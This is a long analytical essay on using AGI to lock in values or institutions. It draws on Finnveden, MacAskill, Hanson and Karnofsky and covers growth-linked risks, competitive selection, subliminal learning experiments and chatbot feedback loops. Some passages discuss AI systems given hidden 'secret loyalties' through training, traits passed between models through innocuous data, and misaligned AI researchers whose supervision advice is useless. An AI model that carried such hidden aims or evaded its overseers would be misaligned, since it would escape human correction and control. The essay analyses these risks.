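If some argument kept changing the AI systems' goals, a very cautious institution could stop anyone from studying it, or even halt all work in philosophy and technology. That would make the institution more stable, but few people would want to live under it. Finnveden and colleagues also warn that constantly resetting and testing AI systems might be a moral catastrophe if those systems have interests.

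### Taking a vote

Individual copies will sometimes get things wrong, so the institution can ask several and follow the majority. If three copies judge independently and each has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that at least two are wrong is

$$3\times0.01^2\times0.99+0.01^3\approx0.0003$$

or about 0.03 per cent. With five copies it falls to about 0.001 per cent.

Majority voting only works if the copies make different mistakes. If all three always go wrong together, the majority is wrong 1 per cent of the time, as often as a single copy. Even if only a tenth of each copy's mistakes came from arguments that mislead every copy, three copies would reach a wrong majority about 0.12 per cent of the time, four times as often as independent ones. Adding more copies could not bring that rate below 0.1 per cent.

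Copies of one AI system have the same training, so they probably share many of their mistakes. Finnveden and colleagues therefore want the voters to have slightly different backgrounds, but they rely on voting only to remove drift that is effectively random. Voting wouldn't help against what *Here Are The Pathways* calls a secret loyalty, where someone with access to the training process gives a system a hidden aim of helping a particular person or group. Every copy would have that aim, and error correction would preserve it as faithfully as the official goals.

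An institution that lasts a million years also has to hold many votes. With an error rate of 0.03 per cent, it would get about three of every 10,000 important decisions wrong. It could survive most of these errors if it could reverse them later, so it would need to be most careful with decisions that change its own rules or its AI systems.

### Preventing disruption

Something outside the institution might still destroy it, but Finnveden and colleagues think natural disasters are unlikely to. Large asteroids and volcanic eruptions threaten humans mainly because dust could block sunlight and kill crops. AI systems don't need food, and they could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the dust cleared.

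Human opponents and rival AI systems are more dangerous, and here the argument relies on the strong assumption that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance. The institution could then build loyal AI systems that far outnumber people and disloyal systems, and use them to watch everybody else.

Constant surveillance by AI would have been far too expensive when Finnveden and colleagues did their calculation. In 2022, renting computing power that probably matches or exceeds that of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, so watching one person around the clock for a year would have cost about $88,000, roughly seven times the world's average output per person. But the price of computing has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold in a decade. Another decade at those rates would bring the annual cost per person to between $290 and $15,000.

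Finnveden and colleagues think the institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons that could threaten it and from leaving to found a rival in space, so it might not have to watch everyone. They are less sure about computer security, since a world run from one centre might be open to attacks that wouldn't work on a more divided one. An alien civilisation could also be stronger than the institution, although they expect billions of years to pass before humans meet one.

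Finnveden and colleagues' conclusion is about what people could do with AGI, a solution to alignment and a dominant institution, but they say little about how likely anyone is to build such an institution. Leaving aliens aside, they think it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, though they admit they can't rule out every source of drift. Nobody has tested any of this on a working institution. For anyone trying to steer the long-run future through politics, the most demanding assumption is probably dominance, because making an institution dominant is already much of the task.

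### Lock-in escape velocity

An institution could come to last forever even if it isn't secure enough to do so at first. MacAskill, writing for Forethought, imagines a world government whose leaders can be fairly sure of staying in power for only 10 years. They use those years to secure the next 20, and those 20 to secure the following 40. If they keep this up, they reach what he calls lock-in escape velocity.

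Whether such an institution lasts depends on how quickly its risk falls. Suppose it has a 10 per cent chance of losing power in the first period. The table compares three possibilities for the periods after that:

| Periods survived | Risk stays at 10% | Risk falls to 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, 2% and so on | Risk halves every period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | 74% | 81% |
| 100 | 3 in 100,000 | 59% | 81% |
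| 1,000,000 | practically zero | 24% | 81% |

An institution has a chance of lasting for ever only if its risks of falling in each period add up to a finite total. If the risk starts at 10 per cent and halves every period, the total is 20 per cent, and the institution has about an 81 per cent chance of lasting for ever. If the risk stays at 10 per cent, the total grows without limit, and the institution is certain to fall eventually. The same is true in the middle column, even though the risk there approaches zero.

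MacAskill's periods also double in length each time, and ten of them add up to 10,230 years. Even with a constant 10 per cent risk of ending in each period, the institution would have a 35 per cent chance of lasting that long, because its risk per year would keep falling.

Past constitutions offer little support for a fall this fast. Their yearly risk of ending drops by only about a quarter between ages 15 and 50, and part of that may be because the weakest ones have already gone. Governments also face new dangers as they age, and their opponents can use the same 10 years to prepare. To reach escape velocity, the leaders would need to improve their defences faster than others found ways around them. MacAskill thinks AI could make this possible, but we can't tell from past governments whether it would.

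### MacAskill's mechanisms and his estimate

MacAskill describes how a dominant power could use AI to fix a constitution in place. The power would train an AGI to understand the constitution and want to enforce it, and build every military and police system to obey that AGI in disputes. It would also store copies of the original AGI in several places and periodically run them to check later versions. He compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, instead of the Supreme Court, what the US Constitution means.

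Two countries could make a binding treaty in much the same way if each could verify that all of the other's military and police AI would obey it. Inspectors would need to understand the internal workings of AI systems far better than anyone can today.

Rulers might also stop dying. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s training an AI to imitate him closely, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. A government might design new citizens, most of them AI systems, to approve of it, so that it would hardly need to watch them. People might also alter their own minds, as when a religious zealot chooses to become unable to doubt. MacAskill adds that some forces that upset governments could weaken, for example if inventors run out of major discoveries or weapons come to favour defenders.

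He expects powerful people to use these methods because they have often tried to entrench their beliefs. Mary I of England had Protestants burned at the stake, and a few years later Elizabeth I executed Catholics and outlawed the Mass. This is good evidence that rulers want to determine the future, but it also shows how soon a successor can undo their work. The case for lock-in therefore depends on whether the technology would prevent such reversals.

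MacAskill estimates that, overall, the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible values are spread around their average. If three independent and equally important questions determined how good the future would be, answering one would reduce the variance by a third. He thinks most of the reduction will come from events other than human extinction or AI systems taking power from humans. The figure is his personal judgment rather than a calculation, so it mainly indicates that he takes lasting political influence about as seriously as survival.

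He also doubts that extinction is as special as longtermists tend to assume. If humans died out but most other mammals didn't, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he thinks there is about a 50 per cent chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. With both chances at 50 per cent, human extinction would have only a 25 per cent chance of leaving the region empty. Preventing extinction would then mostly affect who lives here, and someone who values that must already believe they can predict which civilisation would be better.

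His most encouraging example for the political route is the US Constitution. The founders wrote down liberal values that have survived, in modified form, for over two centuries. If the United States leads the development of superintelligent AI and builds those values into AI-enforced institutions, the founders will have influenced the very long run in a direction they would have liked. That is possible, but theirs is one of 792 constitutions, and most of the others are no longer in force. An adviser in 1789 would have had little reason to expect this one to last.

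### Hanson's objections

Hanson had already criticised an earlier version of this argument in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his 2022 review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. One of his objections is that immortality doesn't keep values stable. Firms, cities and nations can in principle last for ever, yet their values often change a lot. Software doesn't age either, but programmers keep changing it and it degrades. Hanson also sees many good reasons to doubt that an AGI would keep its values in a separate part that learning never changes, as some people imagine.

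*AGI and Lock-in*, which came out the following year, contains a fairly strong reply. Finnveden and colleagues expect that individual systems might drift, and rely on reset copies and supervisors to notice. They don't assume that values sit in a separate part of the system. Nobody can bring back a city's founders to ask whether it has changed too much, so the history of cities doesn't show that this method would fail. But somebody still has to update the supervisors and the software around them as the world changes, and Hanson's point about rot applies to that work. Stored copies also offer no protection if nobody can run them on modern machines.

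Hanson also objects that MacAskill assumes someone will take over the world. Hanson thinks the only scenario in the book that could lead to this is one in which a single AI system rapidly becomes more capable than all of humanity combined, and he has long thought that unlikely. Without a takeover, immortal machines with different values could go on competing.

Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, takes this objection seriously. In *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021), he says competition between societies is the source of change that technology is least likely to remove. But he can imagine it ending. If AI greatly accelerates science, a developer a few months ahead of everyone else might gain the equivalent of several centuries of progress. The major powers might also foresee this danger and agree to divide space among themselves. Forethought's *AGI and World Government*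 (2026), which MacAskill describes as work in progress, considers a similar case in which the first project to build AGI gradually becomes the world's government.

For now, several companies make AI models of similar ability, so a few months' lead hasn't given anyone that kind of power. This is some evidence for Hanson's position, but it would be much weaker evidence if AI systems began to improve themselves far faster than they do today. MacAskill's argument doesn't depend entirely on one power winning. A country could make its constitution permanent and keep a stable share of world power, or several countries could bind themselves by treaty.

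Karnofsky concedes that his case for lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy" and says he is far from confident in it. He still thinks it deserves attention, partly because a society that leaves its future open can always choose lock-in later, whereas a few years under leaders who want lock-in might be enough to make it permanent. If the chance of that were 1 per cent each century, it would probably happen within 7,000 years. This argument assumes that permanent arrangements are possible, which Hanson disputes.

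Karnofsky adds that this century could be the most important one even without lock-in, because it may be the last chance to shape the change from a world run by humans to one run by something else. This weaker claim is easier to defend, but it doesn't support plans that require lasting effects.

### The lock-in paradox

Hanson's most serious objection is to MacAskill's remedies. MacAskill hopes that humanity will keep its options open and perhaps spend centuries working out what a good future would be. He worries that under unrestricted competition, whichever ideology was best at winning wars would control the future instead. So he suggests protecting free speech and political experiments, and even adopting international rules that stop any one country from becoming too populous. He recognises a "lock-in paradox" in this, because people would have to lock in some institutions and ideas to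 prevent a more thorough lock-in of values.

Hanson replies that any body strong enough to limit competition between nations could also impose its own values on them. He guesses that values would converge much faster under such a body than under competition, and complains that MacAskill doesn't consider this risk. He suspects that many supporters of central regulation believe they already know the best values and fear that those values would lose in open competition.

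MacAskill can answer that some lock-in may happen whatever anyone does. In a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), he says people should then push for open-minded, exploratory values. In *Better Futures* (2025) he aims for "viatopia", a state in which the risk of extinction is very low, many moral views can flourish and many futures remain possible. He also lists explicitly temporary commitments among the ways to keep options open. These aims reduce the danger of fixing the wrong values, but somebody would still need the power to protect those aims.

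Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* also criticises MacAskill for treating technology as the cause of lock-in and paying little attention to institutions that can sustain many different values without constant war. On that view, people who fear a single rigid culture should study what has prevented empires and kept cultures diverse.

One way out of the paradox is to fix only the procedure for making changes. Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that resists all changes except those it endorses, such as the results of a democratic vote. An AI enforcer could make sure elections took place and losers gave up power, and leave everything else to the voters. The record of constitutions is mildly encouraging, because those that were easy to amend lasted longer. The founders would have to accept that voters might reject most of what they wanted.

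Even this limited enforcer would have to be strong enough to remove a president who commands an army. If its AI systems were badly aligned, or secretly loyal to someone, nobody else might be strong enough to remove them. Treaties that several countries enforce through their own AI systems would spread that power more widely, which would partly answer Hanson. But they would be harder to set up, because each country would have to let its rivals inspect the software that controls its weapons. Governments are not close to allowing that, and in Geneva they haven't yet decided whether their rules for autonomous weapons will be binding.

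## How faster change and different kinds of mind affect what survives

Hanson says today's economy doubles every 15 years, and diplomats who meet once a year can more or less keep up with that. He thinks an economy run by machines could double about once a month. It would then double 12 times between the diplomats' meetings, as many times as it would in 180 years at today's pace. A law passed just before such a period would be as out of date a year later as a law from 1846 is now.

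Some arrangements wear out with the passage of years, regardless of how much the economy grows. Few people would expect a law from 1846 to shape the present, but a law from the 2020s might still shape a machine society that had gone through the same amount of growth in far fewer years.

### Calendar years and doublings

In his Overcoming Bias post on AI control, Hanson writes that most social rates of change are close to the economy's doubling time. His first guess is that they would all speed up together, and he wants specific reasons before expecting any exceptions. He applies the same rule to wars and revolutions. If he is right, an arrangement would face in about two days the risk it now faces over a year.

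| Chance of ending each year today | Half-life if the risk follows the calendar | Half-life if the risk follows growth and the economy doubles monthly |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 years | 13 days |
| 1% | 69 years | 4.6 months |
| 0.1% | 693 years | 3.8 years |
| 0.01% | 6,931 years | 39 years |

By the same conversion, the 19 years in which half of national constitutions end would become about 39 days.

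Most arrangements probably face both kinds of risk. If c is the risk per calendar year and d the risk per doubling, the chance of surviving t years that contain n doublings is

$$S = e^{-(ct+dn)}$$

If an arrangement faces a 1 per cent risk a year today, half of it from each source, then c is 0.005 and d is 0.075. Monthly doublings would reduce its chance of surviving a year from 99 per cent to 40 per cent.

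Rival products, new inventions and new kinds of dispute arrive faster when more work gets done, so the risks they bring should also arrive faster as growth speeds up. Rust, volcanic eruptions and human ageing happen at the same pace however fast the economy grows. A founder aged 40 today can expect to see the economy double about three more times. If it doubled every month, and growth could go on that long, the same founder would live to see hundreds of doublings. The deaths of human founders and leaders would therefore disturb a fast-growing society much less than they have disturbed past ones.

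Anything with a fixed expiry date would also last much longer relative to the economy. A 20-year patent now expires after the economy has doubled little more than once. If the term stayed the same, a patent owner in the fast economy could charge for the invention over 240 doublings. Patents are among the assets that Hanson expects people to live on once machines do the work. But companies that wanted to use the inventions would have a huge incentive to get the term shortened.

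There is little evidence on which kind of risk matters more. World output has grown about twice as fast since 1913 as in the century before, and Elkins and colleagues found that constitutions have lasted little more than half as long since the First World War. That is close to what Hanson's rule predicts. But many of the later constitutions belonged to newly independent countries, and several countries in Western Europe went against the trend despite growing quickly.

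Computing is a different test because it has changed much faster than the rest of the economy. The amount of computing a dollar buys has doubled between 12 and 37 times since the internet's IPv4 addressing system appeared in 1981, and most networks still use IPv4. This shows that an interface can outlast a great deal of change around it, though one surviving standard can't establish a survival rate.

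Monthly doubling also couldn't continue for long. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts of power, and the sun emits about 4 × 10²⁶ watts. If energy use doubled along with the economy, people and machines would need the sun's entire output after 44 months, or somewhat later if efficiency improved. The economy would grow as much in those 44 months as it would in 660 years at today's rate. If growth today gives an arrangement a 0.1 per cent risk of ending each year, it would have about an even chance of lasting through the 44 doublings. At 1 per cent a year, its chance would be close to one in a thousand.

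If risks do follow growth, an arrangement lasts for as many doublings in a fast economy as in a slow one. Someone who cares about how many lives or decisions it affects may lose nothing, because a year of machine society would contain far more of both. But people would still live at the old speed. Suppose a parliament takes six months to close a loophole in a law while the economy doubles every month. By the time it acts, the economy has grown 64-fold, and whoever profits from the loophole may own much of it.

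Hanson makes a similar point on Overcoming Bias, where he writes that those who don't speed up with the world face larger risks unless they find allies who do. He sees emulations and advanced software as the obvious allies. AI-enforced institutions would be another way to keep an arrangement going without constant human attention.

### Hanson's forecasts and what happened

Hanson, who worked in AI from 1984 to 1993, asked experienced researchers how far their own subfields had progressed. They typically said that in the past 20 years their subfield had come 5 to 10 per cent of the way to human-level ability, with no noticeable acceleration. At that rate, going all the way would take 200 to 400 years, which is Hanson's estimate for engineered AI.

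This was a sensible question at the time. For five decades, researchers who volunteered public predictions had been putting human-level AI about 30 years away, and the earliest of those predictions had already failed. Hanson thought people were more reliable about past progress in a field they knew than about the future of AI as a whole.

He was probably wrong to expect a constant speed. Someone who has covered 5 per cent of the distance in 20 years needs another 380 years at the same pace, but only about 29 if the pace doubles every five years. He also treated the subfields as separate. Training large neural networks on large amounts of data later improved translation, programming and image recognition together. An expert on any one of these could hardly have foreseen that from the subfield's own record.

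The essay's argument about the pace of automation matters more for inheritance than the date does. Hanson observed that computers had become vastly more powerful while displacing human jobs at a modest, steady rate. He suggested that jobs differ enormously in how much computing they need. If those needs are spread evenly over 20 factors of ten, and affordable computing grows tenfold every five years, machines would take over jobs at a steady rate for a century. But if most office jobs lie within a single factor of 100, machines could take over all of those within ten years. A language model that can attempt almost any office task suggests that the narrower range is closer to the truth, which leaves much less time for machines to settle into human roles one by one.

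Forecasts have since tended to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Forecasters with the best records in geopolitics underestimated it the most, and AI experts did so less. The heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. Eighteen months is a short record, and progress was fast throughout, which makes optimists look good.

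Hanson's more recent prediction, in *AI is Acceleration*, that AI systems will change their priorities doesn't depend on his old dates.

### Whether AI or organisations will set the pace

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. By their definition, it will have arrived when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

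Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the increase. From this, Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone has multiplied the pace by 1.7. In their most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4 per cent. They then tried several simple extrapolations, which put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028.

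All of this depends heavily on an estimate for one company, and METR said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), a blog post responding to the forecast, puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent, but says it would be surprising if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody had slowed down.

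Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the pace of AI's effects on society will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's abilities. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but a new drug still has to go through years of clinical trials. They add that AI is improving much faster at tasks whose answers are easy to check than at open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

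The two groups disagree about how soon AI will automate research, but otherwise they are mostly talking about different things. A laboratory could have superhuman researchers while hospitals and courts went on much as before. *My AI Opinions* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates the length of that lag, measured from when AI could do 90 per cent of knowledge jobs to when it is actually doing half of all knowledge work. It gives a 25 per cent chance that this takes less than three years and a 50 per cent chance that it takes less than ten. Personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being used in them, and AI has so far spread faster.

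If the pace of change depends on how quickly organisations adopt AI, steering the future through institutions and infrastructure has a reasonable chance of working. Machines would enter firms and ministries gradually, and each organisation would adapt its existing procedures to them. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expected the use of AI in safety-critical fields to lag decades behind its invention. A standard adopted now could keep gaining users throughout those decades, although its opponents would have just as long to get rid of it. Even Kapoor and colleagues want serious reforms to institutions, so they don't expect the present ones to survive unchanged.

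If Lifland and colleagues are right, a standard published in 2026 might have only a year or two to gather users before machines could redesign the systems around it. That favours whatever is already entrenched, so an addressing system with 45 years of users would be in a much stronger position than a two-year-old protocol for AI agents. Most old arrangements would still be in place when the new machines arrived, because nobody would have had time to replace them, but the machines could then help replace them quickly.

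### Why Hanson expects more to survive with emulations

Hanson expects emulations to preserve more of today's arrangements because an emulation would want friends and a career, as the original person did, and could take over a human's job without anyone redesigning the job. If he is right, money or effort spent on shaping firms, professions and cities would be more likely to affect the machine era.

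He expects this to help even if engineered AI eventually outperforms the emulations. Emulations would gradually modify their own brains, mostly in small ways that made them better at their existing jobs. As engineers came to understand those brains better, they would also build parts of them into other software, because such parts would fit easily into an economy full of emulations. Later machines would therefore inherit something of human minds and organisations, whereas a direct change from humans to engineered AI would be more abrupt.

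Hanson's description of the emulation era is less reassuring. He expects trillions of emulations, most of them copies of fewer than a thousand people. Wages would fall almost to subsistence, and many copies would exist only for one short task. A typical emulation would run a thousand times faster than a human, and democracies would probably give faster voters more votes.

In such a world people might still speak English, own property and go to meetings. But "one person, one vote" would be hard to sustain once a candidate could make a million copies of a supporter, and a minimum wage would have little effect if an employer could copy a willing worker at almost no cost. Human-like minds help to preserve habits and languages, but not rules that work only because people are hard to copy and all live at the same speed.

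Hanson's more gradual path required brain emulations to come before engineered AI, but emulations remain far off, while engineered AI is already speeding up its own development. Unless progress stops or engineered AI invents brain emulation early, society will probably go through the abrupt transition that Hanson thought would preserve less.

### Language models as a third case

Hanson assumed that engineered AI would resemble the software programmers had written for decades. Developers do engineer language models, but they start by training them to predict an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. The models learn human languages, legal concepts, ways of arguing, old programming languages and the conventions of office email. Hanson's essay doesn't discuss this kind of machine, which isn't copied from a human brain but was trained on a large part of what humans have written.

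Engineered AI can therefore fit into existing roles more easily than Hanson had reason to expect. A company can give a language model the same instructions it would give a new employee. Models have also learned how courts, contracts and departments work, so groups of them could set up similar arrangements without being told how.

However, language models can know how a department works without needing one. Hanson expected new arrangements because machines might differ from humans in cost and productivity, and language models differ greatly from people in both. They can be copied in minutes, can read a long report in seconds, and never retire. A firm of language models might start with departments because its human owners can understand them, then drop them when somebody finds a cheaper way to divide the work.

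A single writer also has very little influence on a language model. An emulation gets its character from one brain, but someone who publishes a million words supplies only one ten-millionth of a ten-trillion-word training set. The developers who choose the data and decide how the model should behave have far more influence.

The influence of choices made now may still fade. Suppose 80 per cent of a model's attitude to some question comes from text that the previous model produced, and the other 20 per cent from a fixed archive of human writing. If a developer shifts one model away from the attitude in the archive and nobody repeats the shift, about 11 per cent of it remains after ten generations, or five years at two generations a year. Training on the archive therefore preserves whatever human writers broadly agreed on and removes most later changes. If developers stopped using the archive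 because machines wrote better material, models would no longer return to the attitudes in it, and a chance shift could persist.

### Experiments on what models pass on

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that one model can pass a trait to another through data unrelated to the trait, which they named subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the method and test how robust the effect is. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves wolves, for example, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard answers containing anything except numbers and separators. They then train a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction about wolves, and ask it for its favourite animal. The student sometimes names the same animal as the teacher.

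Nief and colleagues trained most of their students with a cheap method called LoRA. It leaves the model's original weights W₀ alone and learns a correction to them:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

B and A are two narrow matrices, α sets the size of the correction, and the rank r limits how complicated the correction can be. For a 4,000 by 4,000 block of weights, full training adjusts 16 million numbers, while training a rank 8 correction adjusts only 64,000.

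The effect depended on the rank and on the system prompt, a short text, given to a model before each conversation, that describes what it is. The table gives the share of answers that mentioned wolves in tests of Qwen, a small Chinese model that anyone can download. Before training, the share was 8.9 per cent.

| System prompt in training | System prompt in the test | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
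|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen" | The same | 20.8% | 50.4% | 22.0% |
| "You are Qwen" | None | 12.9% | 12.9% | 10.7% |
| "You are ChatGPT" | The same | 97.9% | 95.7% | 17.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT" | "You are Qwen" | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.6% |

A student model that almost always mentioned wolves under one prompt hardly ever did under another. When Nief and colleagues adjusted all the weights instead of using LoRA, the effect disappeared. Some animals, such as dolphins, never transferred, and the researchers saw no transfer in Meta's Llama 3.1.

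These results suggest that subliminal learning is a poor way to preserve a value into the distant future. Developers often change prompts and training methods, and a trait that depends on both would probably disappear within a few generations. But Cloud and colleagues found their most consistent effects in OpenAI's own models, and OpenAI doesn't reveal how its training service works, so Nief and colleagues couldn't check whether the same explanation applies there. Both teams also studied only one step from teacher to student, while inheritance over decades would take many. The finding matters most for traits nobody intended to pass on, since developers who want a successor to share a trait can train it on examples that show the trait openly.

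Values can also pass from one model to the next through the people who use them. Qiu, He and colleagues suggest in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) that a chatbot learns opinions from its users and repeats them, and users then treat its answers as independent support for what they already thought. Developers train the next version on the users' more confident opinions, and the cycle continues.

In their model, a chatbot and N − 1 users try to estimate the same unknown quantity. Everyone keeps receiving honest but noisy evidence. The chatbot gives each user's belief a weight of λ₁, the users give the chatbot's belief a weight of λ₂, and the group never settles on the truth if

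$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

The left side measures how much of a belief returns to the users after one trip through the chatbot. With 100 users and weights of 0.05, a quarter of it returns, so old errors fade and new evidence can correct the group's beliefs. With weights of 0.2, the belief returns at four times its original strength, and errors from the first few rounds grow faster than evidence can correct them. As in David's urn, the start then strongly influences where the group ends up. Millions of users would make the condition easy to meet if the weights stayed the same, but Qiu and colleagues point out that people usually give each voice less weight in a larger group.

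They also simulated the cycle with 100 copies of a small OpenAI model. Each copy held an opinion taken from an internet debate, consulted an "authority" that had read everyone's opinions, and updated its own. The group drifted towards one extreme on all four topics. On one topic, opinions started in two opposing camps, but after 200 rounds nearly all were at about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the same model played every part, and no copy received new evidence, so we may learn more about that model from the result than about people.

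Qiu and colleagues looked for the effect in real use by analysing 837,989 conversations that people had with OpenAI's models over about a year. They measured the variety of users' ideas about morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over the year among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend turned downwards at all three dates when a new version replaced an old one. When the researchers followed heavy users individually, all six measures fell after updates, but only two falls were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and don't know why the drops happened. People may have started using the new versions for different tasks, and the topics someone raises with a chatbot are a rough guide to what they believe.

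Machine minds that learned mainly from one another might meet the condition more easily than humans do, because copies of one model have good reason to trust each other's judgment. Nobody has tested this over many generations.

### Leaving decisions to later AI

If later AI will be much more capable, people today could leave the hard decisions to it. Suppose AI soon does 100 times as much research each year as humans do now. Ten years of human work on how to govern a machine society would then save about five weeks. Later researchers would also know what machine minds are like. Hanson makes part of this argument on Overcoming Bias. He reasons that large programs will have many parts, some of which will need to keep control over others, and he expects people to control advanced software mostly by copying methods the software has discovered.

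William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse reply to this in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They think AI could bring a century's worth of technological progress within a few years, and they agree that it could help with many of the resulting problems. But some problems may arrive before AI is good enough to help, and some chances to act may close early. Their concerns include who controls the most capable systems, how people treat digital minds and who can claim resources in space. For example, AI advice on how to share those resources would come too late if one country had already taken most of them.

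Whether to delay a choice depends on how likely the opportunity is to close and what happens if it does. Suppose someone has a 60 per cent chance of choosing well today and would have a 95 per cent chance with the help of later AI. If the opportunity closes first, chance settles the matter, with a 50 per cent chance of a good result. Waiting is then better if the opportunity has more than about a 22 per cent chance of staying open. If it would instead be closed by people who want something harmful, leaving only a 10 per cent chance of a good result, that threshold rises to about 59 per cent. So people can leave most technical details for later, even if they might miss the opportunity, but they have much more reason to act early on anything that someone else is trying to seize.

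The calculation also assumes that the later AI gives honest advice and that whoever controls it asks for it. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and a misaligned one's advice on how to supervise AI would be of very little use. They want the whole industry to pause development and an international agreement to follow. People would have to decide on that pause before the AI they might have hoped to consult exists.

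## How competition among machine minds affects early arrangements

A company that pauses AI development on its own may lose customers and staff to rivals that carry on. Any arrangement that makes its users slower or more expensive than their competitors can likewise lose users, even if nobody wants to abolish it.

### How selection works

Suppose half of the machine minds in a society need human approval for important decisions and the other half don't. Waiting for approval loses the first half some business, so its resources grow by 2 per cent a year, while the second half's grow by 3 per cent. Both halves reinvest what they earn in more machines of their own kind. After 100 years, the first half has grown about 7-fold and the second 19-fold, so the share of resources held by machines that need approval has fallen from 50 per cent to about 27 per cent, even if nobody objected to human approval.

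If a design starts with a share $s_0$ of all resources and grows d a year more slowly than its rivals, its share after t years is roughly

$$s(t)=\frac{s_0}{s_0+(1-s_0)\,e^{dt}}$$

| Slower growth each year | Starts at 50%, after 100 years | Starts at 50%, after 1,000 years | Starts at 99%, after 100 years | Starts at 99%, after 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 48% | 27% | 99% | 97% |
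| 1 point | 27% | 5 in 100,000 | 97% | 0.4% |
| 5 points | 0.7% | practically zero | 40% | practically zero |

A large head start delays the decline but doesn't prevent it. In the economy Hanson imagines, which doubles about once a month, small differences in growth rate would matter much sooner. A design that takes 33 days to double its resources when its rival takes 30 would fall from half of their combined resources to about 9 per cent in three years.

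The design with human approval is still seven times larger after a century than it was at the start, which is enough for someone who only wanted it to exist somewhere but not for someone who wanted it to govern most of the machine society. If the two designs competed for something fixed, such as land, the slower growth of the design with human approval would make it shrink in absolute size as well as in share.

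Selection works like this only if new machines inherit the design and the same design stays at a disadvantage. If the advantage switched between the two designs every ten years, neither design's share would ever exceed about 52.5 per cent.

In *Long Views Are Competitive*, Hanson argues that competition matters more to the survival of firms and species over longer periods. A firm with slightly higher costs than its rivals will probably survive the next year, but is less likely to survive for decades. He complains that people who claim to take a long view mostly debate what they want and assume that somebody can control competition. A commenter concluded instead that if fierce competition leads to the same result whatever people do now, they should plan for weak competition, the only case in which their choices matter. That is sensible advice about where to put effort, but it gives no reason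 to expect weak competition.

### Hanson's competitive universe

Hanson argues in *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe* that competitors for the future have already shaped the world. Natural selection favoured organisms that made later organisms resemble them. Nations, languages, religions and firms have spread similarly, and successful empires made conquered peoples more like themselves. If he is right, anyone with a plan for the distant future should expect rivals to seek small advantages and try to undermine it. Most competitors lose, so even keeping pace with rivals for a while would be an achievement.

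He therefore suggests joining a strong existing alliance instead of working alone. A loyal member can still try to prevent the end of civilisation and promote innovation, as an independent altruist might, but with the trust and support of a large group. On this view, someone who wants decentralised security in a machine society should try to convince a powerful government or chip maker that it would gain from adopting this approach.

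The advice has a drawback, because the alliance will probably drop the design if it proves to be a disadvantage. A new member also changes little if the alliance would have won anyway.

Hanson accepts that if today's alliances severely neglect the distant future, someone who cares about it could mostly ignore them. Some evidence suggests that they do neglect it, since they save surprisingly little and are bad at large projects. About 8 per cent of world production goes into projects that cost over a billion dollars each, and these usually run late, go over budget and cost more than they are worth. Groups that have won so far may have won for reasons unrelated to long-term planning, which would leave more room for outsiders than Hanson's picture suggests.

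### Whether anyone has chosen the future

The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel argues in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that humanity has never really controlled its future. Nobody decided 10,000 years ago that farming would replace hunting and gathering, or that slavery and large states would follow. He thinks no generation can choose the future while competition is strong or societies change substantially at random. So people who worry that AI will make humanity "lose control" need to say what it would be losing. One answer he offers is that it would lose a rare opportunity, because people might for the first time coordinate well enough to choose a future and make it last. They could miss that opportunity through political failure even if every AI system did what its users wanted.

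A reader objected that cultural differences can persist for centuries, citing vegetarianism, which has long been much more common in India than in China. Garfinkel agreed, and added that Europe has been mostly Christian and the Middle East mostly Muslim for more than a thousand years. But he guesses that without technological and economic change, the average society of 1000 AD would have differed less than half as much from that of 10,000 BC. These examples fit the arithmetic of selection fairly well. A religion can last if it puts its followers at little disadvantage in competition with their neighbours, while hunter-gatherers lost their land because of how they lived.

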